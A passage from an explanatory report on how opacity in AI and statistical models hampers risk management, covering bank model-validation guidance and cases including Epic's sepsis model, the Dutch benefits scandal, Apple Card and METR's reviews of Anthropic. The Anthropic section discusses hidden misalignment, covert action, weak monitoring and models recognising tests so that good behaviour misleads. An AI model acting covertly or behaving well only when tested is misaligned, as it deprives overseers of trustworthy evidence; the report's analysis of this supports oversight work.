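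A sound model may also look wrong. Dutch supervisors have pointed out that the rules for capital models call for "plausible and intuitive" results, but an AI model can produce unintuitive results and still estimate credit exposure better than a traditional model. If validators can't find out why a result is strange, they can't tell whether it reflects a real pattern or an error.

The 2011 US guidance expected staff who relied on a model to question its assumptions when its output didn't make sense. A clerk who sees a score of 520 for someone with a spotless record can report it, but can't tell which assumption is wrong. Large language models add another difficulty because they choose words partly at random. If one leaves an income out of a summary, the clerk may run it again and get a correct summary.

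Some guidelines require a formal process whenever a model changes, but it is unclear what counts as a change in a model that updates itself as new data arrive. If the vendor's network retrained every night, a bank that treated each update as a change would never finish validating it, but ignoring the updates would mean relying on outdated tests.

Internal auditors generally check only whether the bank follows its own procedures. They could confirm that the validators ran SHAP, filed the results and obtained approval, even if no one had established that the attributions were true. Some texts, including the UK principles, also call for an independent review of whether the models themselves are sound. That reviewer faces the same difficulty as the validators.

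Banks apply all these steps more strictly to riskier models, and complexity is one factor that raises a model's risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that explainability matters most for the models that lack it. From a loan applicant's side, this seems reasonable, since a bank should face the hardest questions about a loan model that nobody can follow. But the guidelines don't explicitly cover what a bank owes the customers its models affect. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend adding notice that AI is in use, simple explanations and a way to complain.

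### Why a vendor's missing documents weaken validation

Banks generally have to meet the same requirements for models they buy as for models they build. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (cited in Pérez-Cruz et al.), half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used because it relied on third-party models. Few firms have the money or computing power to build their own large language models, so this reliance is unlikely to change soon.

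Missing documents can make even a well-run test uninformative. Suppose the bank tests the vendor's secret network on old loans to see how many defaulters it flags. If the vendor trained it on credit bureau records that include some of the same borrowers, the network will look better than it is, just as a language model does on test questions it has already seen.

A list of the training records would let the bank leave those borrowers out of the test. Even the date of the latest record would help, because the bank could test the network only on loans made after that date. Many of those loans, however, would be too recent to have defaulted. Feature attributions would not reveal the problem, because they don't show whether the borrower was in the training data.

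Hiring outside validators may not help either. Some jurisdictions require banks to use them, but a vendor may refuse to tell the validators how its model works or was trained, on the grounds that this information is proprietary.

Supervisors have dealt with the problem in different ways. The 2011 US guidance allowed banks to rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. Japan's financial regulator accepts that validation may have to use the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates takes the strictest position and forbids firms to treat a third-party model as fit for purpose if they do not fully understand it.

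Taken literally, the Emirati rule would exclude every commercial large language model, since even the developers don't fully understand them. The Japanese approach lets validation go ahead, so it puts little pressure on vendors to disclose more. Sensitivity analysis would recover the whole loan formula, but not the source of the repayment records. For a decision as important as a loan, a bank would do better to insist on a few specific documents than to accept whatever the vendor offers.

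### What supervisors might accept in place of an explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that guidelines for critical decisions could require models people can understand directly, or at least sufficiently informative explanation methods, probably several. Each bank would set its own explainability standard for each use, with stricter standards where a decision affects customers or a mistake would be expensive. Developers who chose a complex model would have to show how much better it performed than a simpler one, including on unusual inputs.

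The paper also accepts a trade-off in which a bank could use a model that falls somewhat short of the standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reason that banning such models could stop banks and insurers from using better tools to manage risk and serve customers. They note that Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute doubt that complex models always predict better. Rudin's argument about structured data supports this doubt, and where it holds, no bank would qualify for the exception.

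In return for the exception, the bank would need extra safeguards, including repeated tests of whether outputs stay consistent, close monitoring, better data control, human oversight, and "circuit breakers" that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions. The bank should also be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

These safeguards protect against different failures, and some would miss the ones described earlier. A network that wrongly favours recent movers every time would pass a consistency test. A circuit breaker might stop a model that suddenly approved twice as many loans, but not one that drifted slowly for two years. Human oversight is also weaker than people might expect, since participants in the experiments on AI advice accepted most of the wrong recommendations with or without an explanation.

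The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, gave a reason to be cautious about such exceptions in 2024, when it said that nobody can critically assess results they can't understand, explain or reproduce. FINMA looked more closely at explainability when a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. It wanted to know what drove the results and how the application behaved under different conditions. A firm can test how a model behaves under different conditions without understanding how it works, so FINMA's practice leaves more room for complex models than its general statement suggests.

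As with medical diagnosis, how far performance can replace understanding a model depends on how soon anyone learns whether the model was right. If a fraud detector blocks a genuine payment, the customer will probably complain within days, so the exception is much easier to justify for fraud detection than for loans, where the bank learns the outcome years later or never.

Capital models are a special case. Banks must hold capital to absorb losses, and some calculate part of the requirement with their own models. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate regulatory capital for credit risk. A model that underestimates risk would leave the bank with too little capital, but banning complex models would give banks less reason to develop ones that measure risk better. As a compromise, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models only for certain risks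 and exposures, or subjecting them to a stricter output floor.

An output floor is a minimum capital requirement, set as a percentage of what the standard calculation for all banks requires. Suppose the standard method requires 100 million in capital and the bank's network calculates 60 million. Basel III, the current international rules, sets the floor at 72.5% when fully phased in, so the bank must hold at least 72.5 million. A floor of 85% would raise this to 85 million. The floor limits the damage from a faulty model even if nobody discovers the fault, but it protects only the bank and its creditors, not someone wrongly refused a loan.

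### The new American guidance

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a joint text. The Federal Reserve issued it with a covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it through Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

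The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or engage in an unsafe practice. The consulting firm Charles River Associates (2026) describes the 2011 guidance as comparatively prescriptive but says the new version keeps its main elements, including documentation, validation, monitoring and oversight of third-party models.

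The new guidance does not use the words "transparency" or "explainability". Its closest term is "interpretability measures", which it lists as one practical way to assess whether a model is conceptually sound. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and its 2021 handbook on model risk. The handbook had required banks to determine whether the explainability of a hard-to-evaluate model was appropriate to its use. Only seven months before the withdrawal, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited that requirement as an example for other regulators.

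The new definitions would cover some of the bank's systems but not others. The neural network that scores loans is covered, because the principles apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. The guidance excludes "simple arithmetic calculations", so it may not cover the three-weight formula, although the vendor used statistics to set the weights. The agent that reads payslips is out of scope because the agencies consider generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving". They leave each bank to choose suitable controls for these systems.

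Commentators disagree about what the exclusion means. The opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, in American Banker, complains that bankers must now resolve many concerns about AI agents themselves. Another American Banker piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework, and that the new guidance recognises the risk of not using models as well as the risk of using bad ones. This reasoning is similar to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' case for their proposed exception, but the American guidance doesn't include their safeguards.

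In April, the agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. More than seven months later, they do not appear to have issued it.

The OCC (2026) has partly filled the gap in another way, by publishing a framework in November to help its examiners assess banks' use of "super intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems. Examiners can use it to decide what to look at, but it creates no requirements for banks. Under the framework, risk depends more on what could go wrong than on how sophisticated the technology is, so a simple agent that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

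*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability among several factors a bank may consider when it classifies a use by risk under this framework, along with whether a decision can be reversed and how sensitive the data are. It also notes that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the rules. "Transparency" appears in the name of a separate component on reporting, which covers internal reports on matters including incidents and important uses of AI, as well as notices required by law or contract. A bank could do all this reporting well without learning anything about how a vendor trained its model.

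Examiners are collecting more evidence about how banks handle AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report from June that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that an association of state regulators published questions, documents and risk tiers for such examinations in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. If they published anonymised totals, outsiders could finally see how often banks failed to validate a model because a vendor withheld information, and how often because nobody could explain the output.

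The 2026 guidance acknowledges that vendors may withhold a model's code, data or methodology, but still calls it sound practice for a bank to understand the model's design and development data. It recommends monitoring the model and comparing its output with real outcomes, but does not advise banks on what to do if the vendor refuses to describe the data. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls the new expectations for validating vendor models "streamlined".

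In September 2026, regulators said that core service providers, the companies that run banks' basic account systems, sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt banks' checks on suppliers, as Campbell reported in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (2026). The regulators were drawing on their own supervisory experience, though it concerns banking software in general and not only AI.

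The agencies also proposed new guidance on third-party risk that month. Under the proposal, banks would remain liable for what their providers do when carrying out regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Comments are open until 16 December, as Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports. Like the April text, the proposal is not binding. Liability gives a bank a good reason to demand documents from its vendor, but a small bank may have no other supplier if the vendor refuses.

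### Canada, the UK and insurance

Canada's banking supervisor, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors all address explainability directly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed a 2023 draft of the Canadian text, and the supervisor has since published a final version.

| Text | Status | What it says about explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, draft guideline E-23, 2023 | Final version takes effect in May 2027 | Validation should ensure that relevant stakeholders can understand the model |
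| UK principles for banks, 2023 | Supervisory principles | Lack of explainability adds to a model's complexity, which affects its risk rating |
| International insurance paper, 2025 | Guidance on applying existing principles | Insurers should explain outcomes meaningfully, above all where they affect customers or solvency |
| OCC handbook, 2021 | Withdrawn in April 2026 | The level of explainability should suit the model's use |
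| US guidance, April 2026 | No enforceable standards | No requirement; interpretability measures are one option in validation |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | For examiners only | Explainability may be a factor in classifying risk |

Under the Canadian draft's wording, validators might have to reject a neural network that the relevant stakeholders couldn't understand, whereas under the UK principles the same network would receive a higher risk rating and closer scrutiny because it is opaque. The difference depends partly on who counts as a relevant stakeholder, since a specialist on the validation team may understand a model that the loan officers do not.

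The insurance paper offers the widest choice of responses. Insurers could use only simple systems, or restrict complex ones to checking and refining traditional models. They could require explanation tools such as SHAP alongside a complex system, while recognising the tools' limits. If the risk is high or the tools are inadequate, they could consider a simpler model. Where insurers can't explain a highly complex system well enough, the paper recommends documented safeguards such as human oversight and stricter data management. It also advises insurers to give auditors and supervisors more technical detail than they give policyholders.

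The insurance supervisors are concerned about solvency as well as fairness. An insurer using an opaque pricing model might charge too little for certain risks and not notice until the claims arrived and it lost money. An explanation could expose the error earlier by showing, for example, that the model gave almost no weight to flood risk.

Their example of an explanation for a customer is less convincing. It attributes 40% of the influence on a car insurance premium to driving history, 30% to the type of vehicle and 20% to location. These figures don't show whether each factor raised or lowered the premium, and they leave 10% unexplained. A customer with a clean record might assume their driving had raised their premium when it had earned them a discount.

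## Cases in which opacity impeded risk management

Investigators have examined four cases in which people could not find out enough about an automated system, involving American hospitals, the Dutch tax office, a credit card and an AI developer. The cases aren't a representative sample, because most of them attracted attention only after someone suspected a problem. A hospital that bought a badly documented model and had no trouble with it would have little to publish. The cases can therefore show how opacity impedes risk management, but not how often it does.

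### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and can alert staff to high scores. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a penalised logistic regression. Such a model adds up weighted inputs, much like the three-weight loan formula, and converts the total into a probability, so it is fairly easy to explain. But hospitals lacked reliable evidence of how well it worked on patients like theirs.

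In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their hospital's patients. They calculated its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a review that cites the study, adds that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

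Suppose that 70 of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop sepsis. At those rates, the model would flag about 190 patients, of whom 23 would have sepsis, and would miss the other 47 sepsis cases. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have expected fewer missed cases, fewer false alarms or both. Risk management therefore failed at the analysis step, in which the hospital estimates how likely each kind of error is.

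Epic objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning that hospitals should do before turning on the alerts. This objection has some force against the alert figures, because a hospital can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms or lower it to miss fewer cases. It has less force against the AUC, which takes every threshold into account. Epic also said that administrators at its customers' hospitals could see the formula and its inputs. If so, the formula was less secret than the word "proprietary" suggests, though only to Epic's customers.

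In outside tests at different hospitals, the same model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons why Epic's own tests showed better results. One is that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so a high score after the order may look like a successful prediction without giving the doctor new information. Another is that some tests identified sepsis cases using labels not based on clinical criteria.

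A hospital could have discovered the weak performance by running the model silently. The software would calculate scores without showing alerts, and staff would later compare the scores with the diagnoses. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them internally. Silent testing becomes harder after installation. The researchers could not run both versions of Epic's model silently because the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients.

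In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
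|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. On the same visits, the first version's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and its performance fell more when the researchers counted only the warnings that came before a doctor showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The second version uses hundreds of decision trees, which are harder to follow than the first version's weighted sum, so a hospital that chose between them by ease of explanation would have kept the worse one. Epic also changed the inputs, the definition of sepsis and the local adjustment, so the comparison doesn't refute Rudin's view that simple models can match complex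 ones.

Epic could not have told a hospital the right threshold in any document. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37 instead of using 14, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases. Epic could, however, have warned the hospital about the exclusion in the last row of the table. It advises customers to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, and at Michigan this excluded almost a third of the sepsis cases. A doctor who had not read that advice might assume that the model covered those patients too.

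By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues got Epic's own accuracy figures for the second version from two Epic employees in a Microsoft Teams meeting, more than two years after its release. Those figures (0.83 to 0.86) were close to the researchers' own. The researchers did not set out to measure the effect on deaths, so their findings do not establish how many patients either version harmed.

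### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays benefits that help parents afford childcare. For several years, it used a model to score applications by their risk of containing errors, and officials checked the high-scoring ones by hand before the office paid. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials received no reasons for the scores. Parents who asked what they had done wrong also struggled to get an answer.

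An official who knows only that an application is "high risk" does not know where to look for an error, and may start to treat the score as a sign of fraud. DutchNews.nl (2021), citing Amnesty's findings, reported that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. If the screen had shown citizenship as a reason for the score, an official might have objected. Being foreign is not evidence that a form contains errors, though the tax office had grounds to ask whether a foreign applicant was entitled to the benefit.

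The officials therefore had no explanation of each score, and parents and the public had no list of the inputs. Risk identification failed first. Discrimination was a foreseeable risk of a model that scored people by citizenship, and a published list of inputs would have exposed it without any technical analysis. Risk treatment also failed, because it is difficult for someone manually checking a score to catch the model's mistakes without knowing what the score is based on.

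Amnesty campaigns against such systems, but the Dutch data protection authority independently reached a similar conclusion. In its July 2020 report on how the tax office collected and used applicants' nationality, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the authority judged the use of nationality in the model unlawful and discriminatory. It also examined the use of nationality outside the model, in assessing applications and pursuing organised fraud, which removing the model would not have ended.

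The authority had trouble getting the facts even though it had a legal right to them. Its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax office had repeatedly put investigators on the wrong track and had not always told the truth straight away, according to Nextens, a Dutch trade publication on tax. As a result, the investigation took much longer than planned.

The consequences were so severe because of the tax office's policies, not because of the model. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes how tens of thousands of parents, mostly on low incomes, faced false accusations of fraud. Under the tax office's strict reading of the law, which the courts upheld until 2019, a parent who had made a small mistake could have to repay the whole benefit. Officials also refused payment plans to many parents they suspected of bad faith.

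Suppose officials check 1,000 families and find that 100 have each made a mistake worth 500 euros on a benefit of 20,000. Together, these families owe 50,000 euros if each repays only the amount of the mistake, but 2 million if each has to repay the whole benefit. Fairer selection would change which families are among the 1,000 but not how harshly officials treat them. If full repayment is required, a more accurate model would make matters worse, because officials would find more families with small mistakes to punish.

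Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a Q&A on its investigation, calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. That seems right, because the model helped to decide who came under suspicion, but the law and the officials determined the consequences. Nobody has shown how many of the falsely accused parents first came to the office's attention through a score, so the model's share of the harm is unknown.

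The tax office stopped using the model in July 2020 because it did not comply with the GDPR, and later published the model at parliament's request. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax office 2.75 million euros at the end of 2021, Nextens reports. In May 2026, a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times.

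### Apple Card

Apple launched a credit card in 2019 with the bank Goldman Sachs, which approved applicants and set their credit limits. That November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him far more credit than it had offered his wife. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that he had received ten times his wife's limit, although the couple had no separate accounts or assets. He added that it was "hard to get to a human for a correction", according to PaymentsJournal.

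The New York State Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. Its staff had read several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. They looked for two kinds of discrimination, which FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* summarises. They checked the bank's policies for disparate treatment, which means judging applicants by their sex. They also checked the data for disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that doesn't mention sex still leads to unequal outcomes.

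The investigators found no evidence of unlawful discrimination of either kind. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had comparable outcomes. A lender may assess spouses separately even if they share bank accounts and credit cards, though many customers had believed that such couples should receive the same offer. If a husband opened a credit card account 15 years ago and later added his wife as an authorised user, they may both think of it as their card, but the bank counts the 15 years of repayments mainly in his favour.

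Women could still have received less credit than men overall. If wives are more often the authorised users, a bank that rewards account holders will tend to offer women less, even though it treats women and men with the same record alike. The regulator applied fair lending law, and some of the people who complained had a broader idea of fairness.

According to Banking Dive, the regulator criticised the bank's customer service and a perceived lack of transparency, which it said had undermined trust in the lending decisions. Customers had no explanation of their own credit limits. American law mainly requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, so someone who accepts a card with a disappointingly low limit may receive none. Approved applicants also had no effective way to challenge their limits, because the bank made them wait six months before they could appeal.

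The failure was in risk treatment, the stage at which complaints and appeals should correct individual mistakes. A customer with a false missed payment on file could have spent six months with a credit limit that was too low. Giving customers two or three specific reasons for a decision and an immediate right of appeal would probably have resolved many of the complaints. During the investigation, the bank dropped the six-month wait, and the bank and Apple set out to improve transparency and help rejected applicants build their credit.

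The investigation also shows why an explanation cannot replace access to data. Even a perfect explanation of one woman's credit limit would not have shown whether the bank treated women worse in general. The regulator answered that question using statistics, without explaining any particular limit.

The Apple Card also had problems that better explanations did not fix. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay more than $89 million, mostly for mishandling disputes about card charges and misleading customers about interest-free payment plans. The case did not concern sex discrimination or how the bank set credit limits.

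### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Customers and benefit claimants usually deal with a finished decision, but developers of the most advanced AI models have the harder task of judging the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Anthropic publishes reports on this risk, and METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several sections of them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for the work, although AI companies have given it access to and free use of their models.

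METR (2026) had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim about the risk from models that automate AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It supported the rating with eight claims, including that its models probably can't do much covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. According to the same post, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its misuse filters that it had not noticed at the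 time.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic had trained them well or guarded against misbehaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

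The reason for the agreement matters as much as the rating. If the risk is low because training gives models the right aims, a more capable model trained the same way might also be safe. But if it is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, the risk has to be reassessed for each more capable model. A bank that recorded only "low" in its risk register would not know when to review the entry.

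Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who read all 186 pages would therefore have overestimated one of the main safeguards. Audits of system cards would not have detected this problem, because they count what developers have published, and Anthropic had published a long description of its monitoring.

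Full publication would have corrected that impression but would not have settled whether the models were misaligned. Nobody, inside or outside Anthropic, can yet read a model's aims directly from its weights, which is a failure of explainability. Anthropic therefore has to infer those aims largely from the model's behaviour in tests. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, in which case good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment than it seems.

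Anthropic had the right to block METR's October review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing. According to a Japanese press report by Akinai (2026), Anthropic then announced on 15 October that it had begun to expand METR's access, giving six METR staff almost the same use of its internal tools and systems as its own risk team and keeping no veto over their risk analysis.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on more internal evidence and contained more redactions. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of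 the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is more than readers of the August report knew about the monitoring examples. But they can't judge the missing evidence for themselves, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so a different evaluator might have interpreted it differently.

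METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its work. In public, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

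These statements are consistent, but they would lead to different decisions. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could describe a speed-up of 1.2, which leaves plenty of time before a threshold of 2, or one of 1.97, which leaves almost none. The public needed the estimate and its uncertainty, which would have told competitors little about how to build a model. Opacity impeded evaluation, because outsiders could not tell how close the company was to a level it had itself treated as a warning.

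Anthropic says it made the November redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions on 27 November, and Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland replied on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White broadly accepts METR's conclusions but declines to give the committee the unredacted text. White calls the redacted information highly commercially sensitive, but concedes that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The letter describes this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

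The safety part of this argument deserves some weight, because if faster AI development is dangerous, so are instructions for speeding it up. But the redaction can also protect a company's profits, and outsiders can't tell which purpose it serves without seeing the redacted material. A second independent evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without publishing the evidence.

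In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to rely on auditors to verify companies' claims. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and good results may only mean that a model has learned to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore thinks that safety standards can't develop from judgements that nobody else can examine. On this view, a second evaluator would help less, because both might use the same untested methods.

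### What opacity contributed in each case

| Case | Missing information | Missing explanation | Step most affected | What would have helped | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | Performance on each hospital's own patients | Little in the first version, a weighted sum | Analysis | A silent trial before use | Different results at each hospital |
| Dutch benefits | The model's inputs, including citizenship | Why an application scored high | Identification, then treatment | A published list of inputs, and reasons for officials | Full repayment for small mistakes |
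| Apple Card | Data on how women and men fared, until the regulator obtained it | Why a customer had a particular limit | Treatment | Specific reasons and a prompt appeal | Disagreement about what spouses are owed |
| Anthropic | Examples of monitoring, and most of the key evidence on acceleration | What aims a model has | Evaluation | A second evaluator with full access | No reliable test for misalignment |

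Some of the harm in each case would have occurred even without opacity. The harm also varied greatly between cases. The Dutch families suffered most, and much of their suffering was due to the law. Investigators found no unlawful discrimination at Apple Card, and METR did not find that Anthropic's models had caused a catastrophe or were about to.

Hindsight makes the missing information look more decisive than it may have been. Anyone who knows that the first sepsis model performed badly will see the antibiotics in its list of inputs as a warning sign. A hospital committee reading that list in 2018 might have found them a sensible input, since patients with serious infections receive antibiotics. The Dutch citizenship input is a stronger example of opacity hiding a problem, because a reader could have objected to it without knowing how the scandal ended.

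Organisations that deal with opacity in time leave much less evidence. The municipality that had its recruitment tool assessed before installing it found the gaps in its records while it could still fix them. If the new logs prevent a wrongful rejection, no candidate will complain and nobody will investigate.
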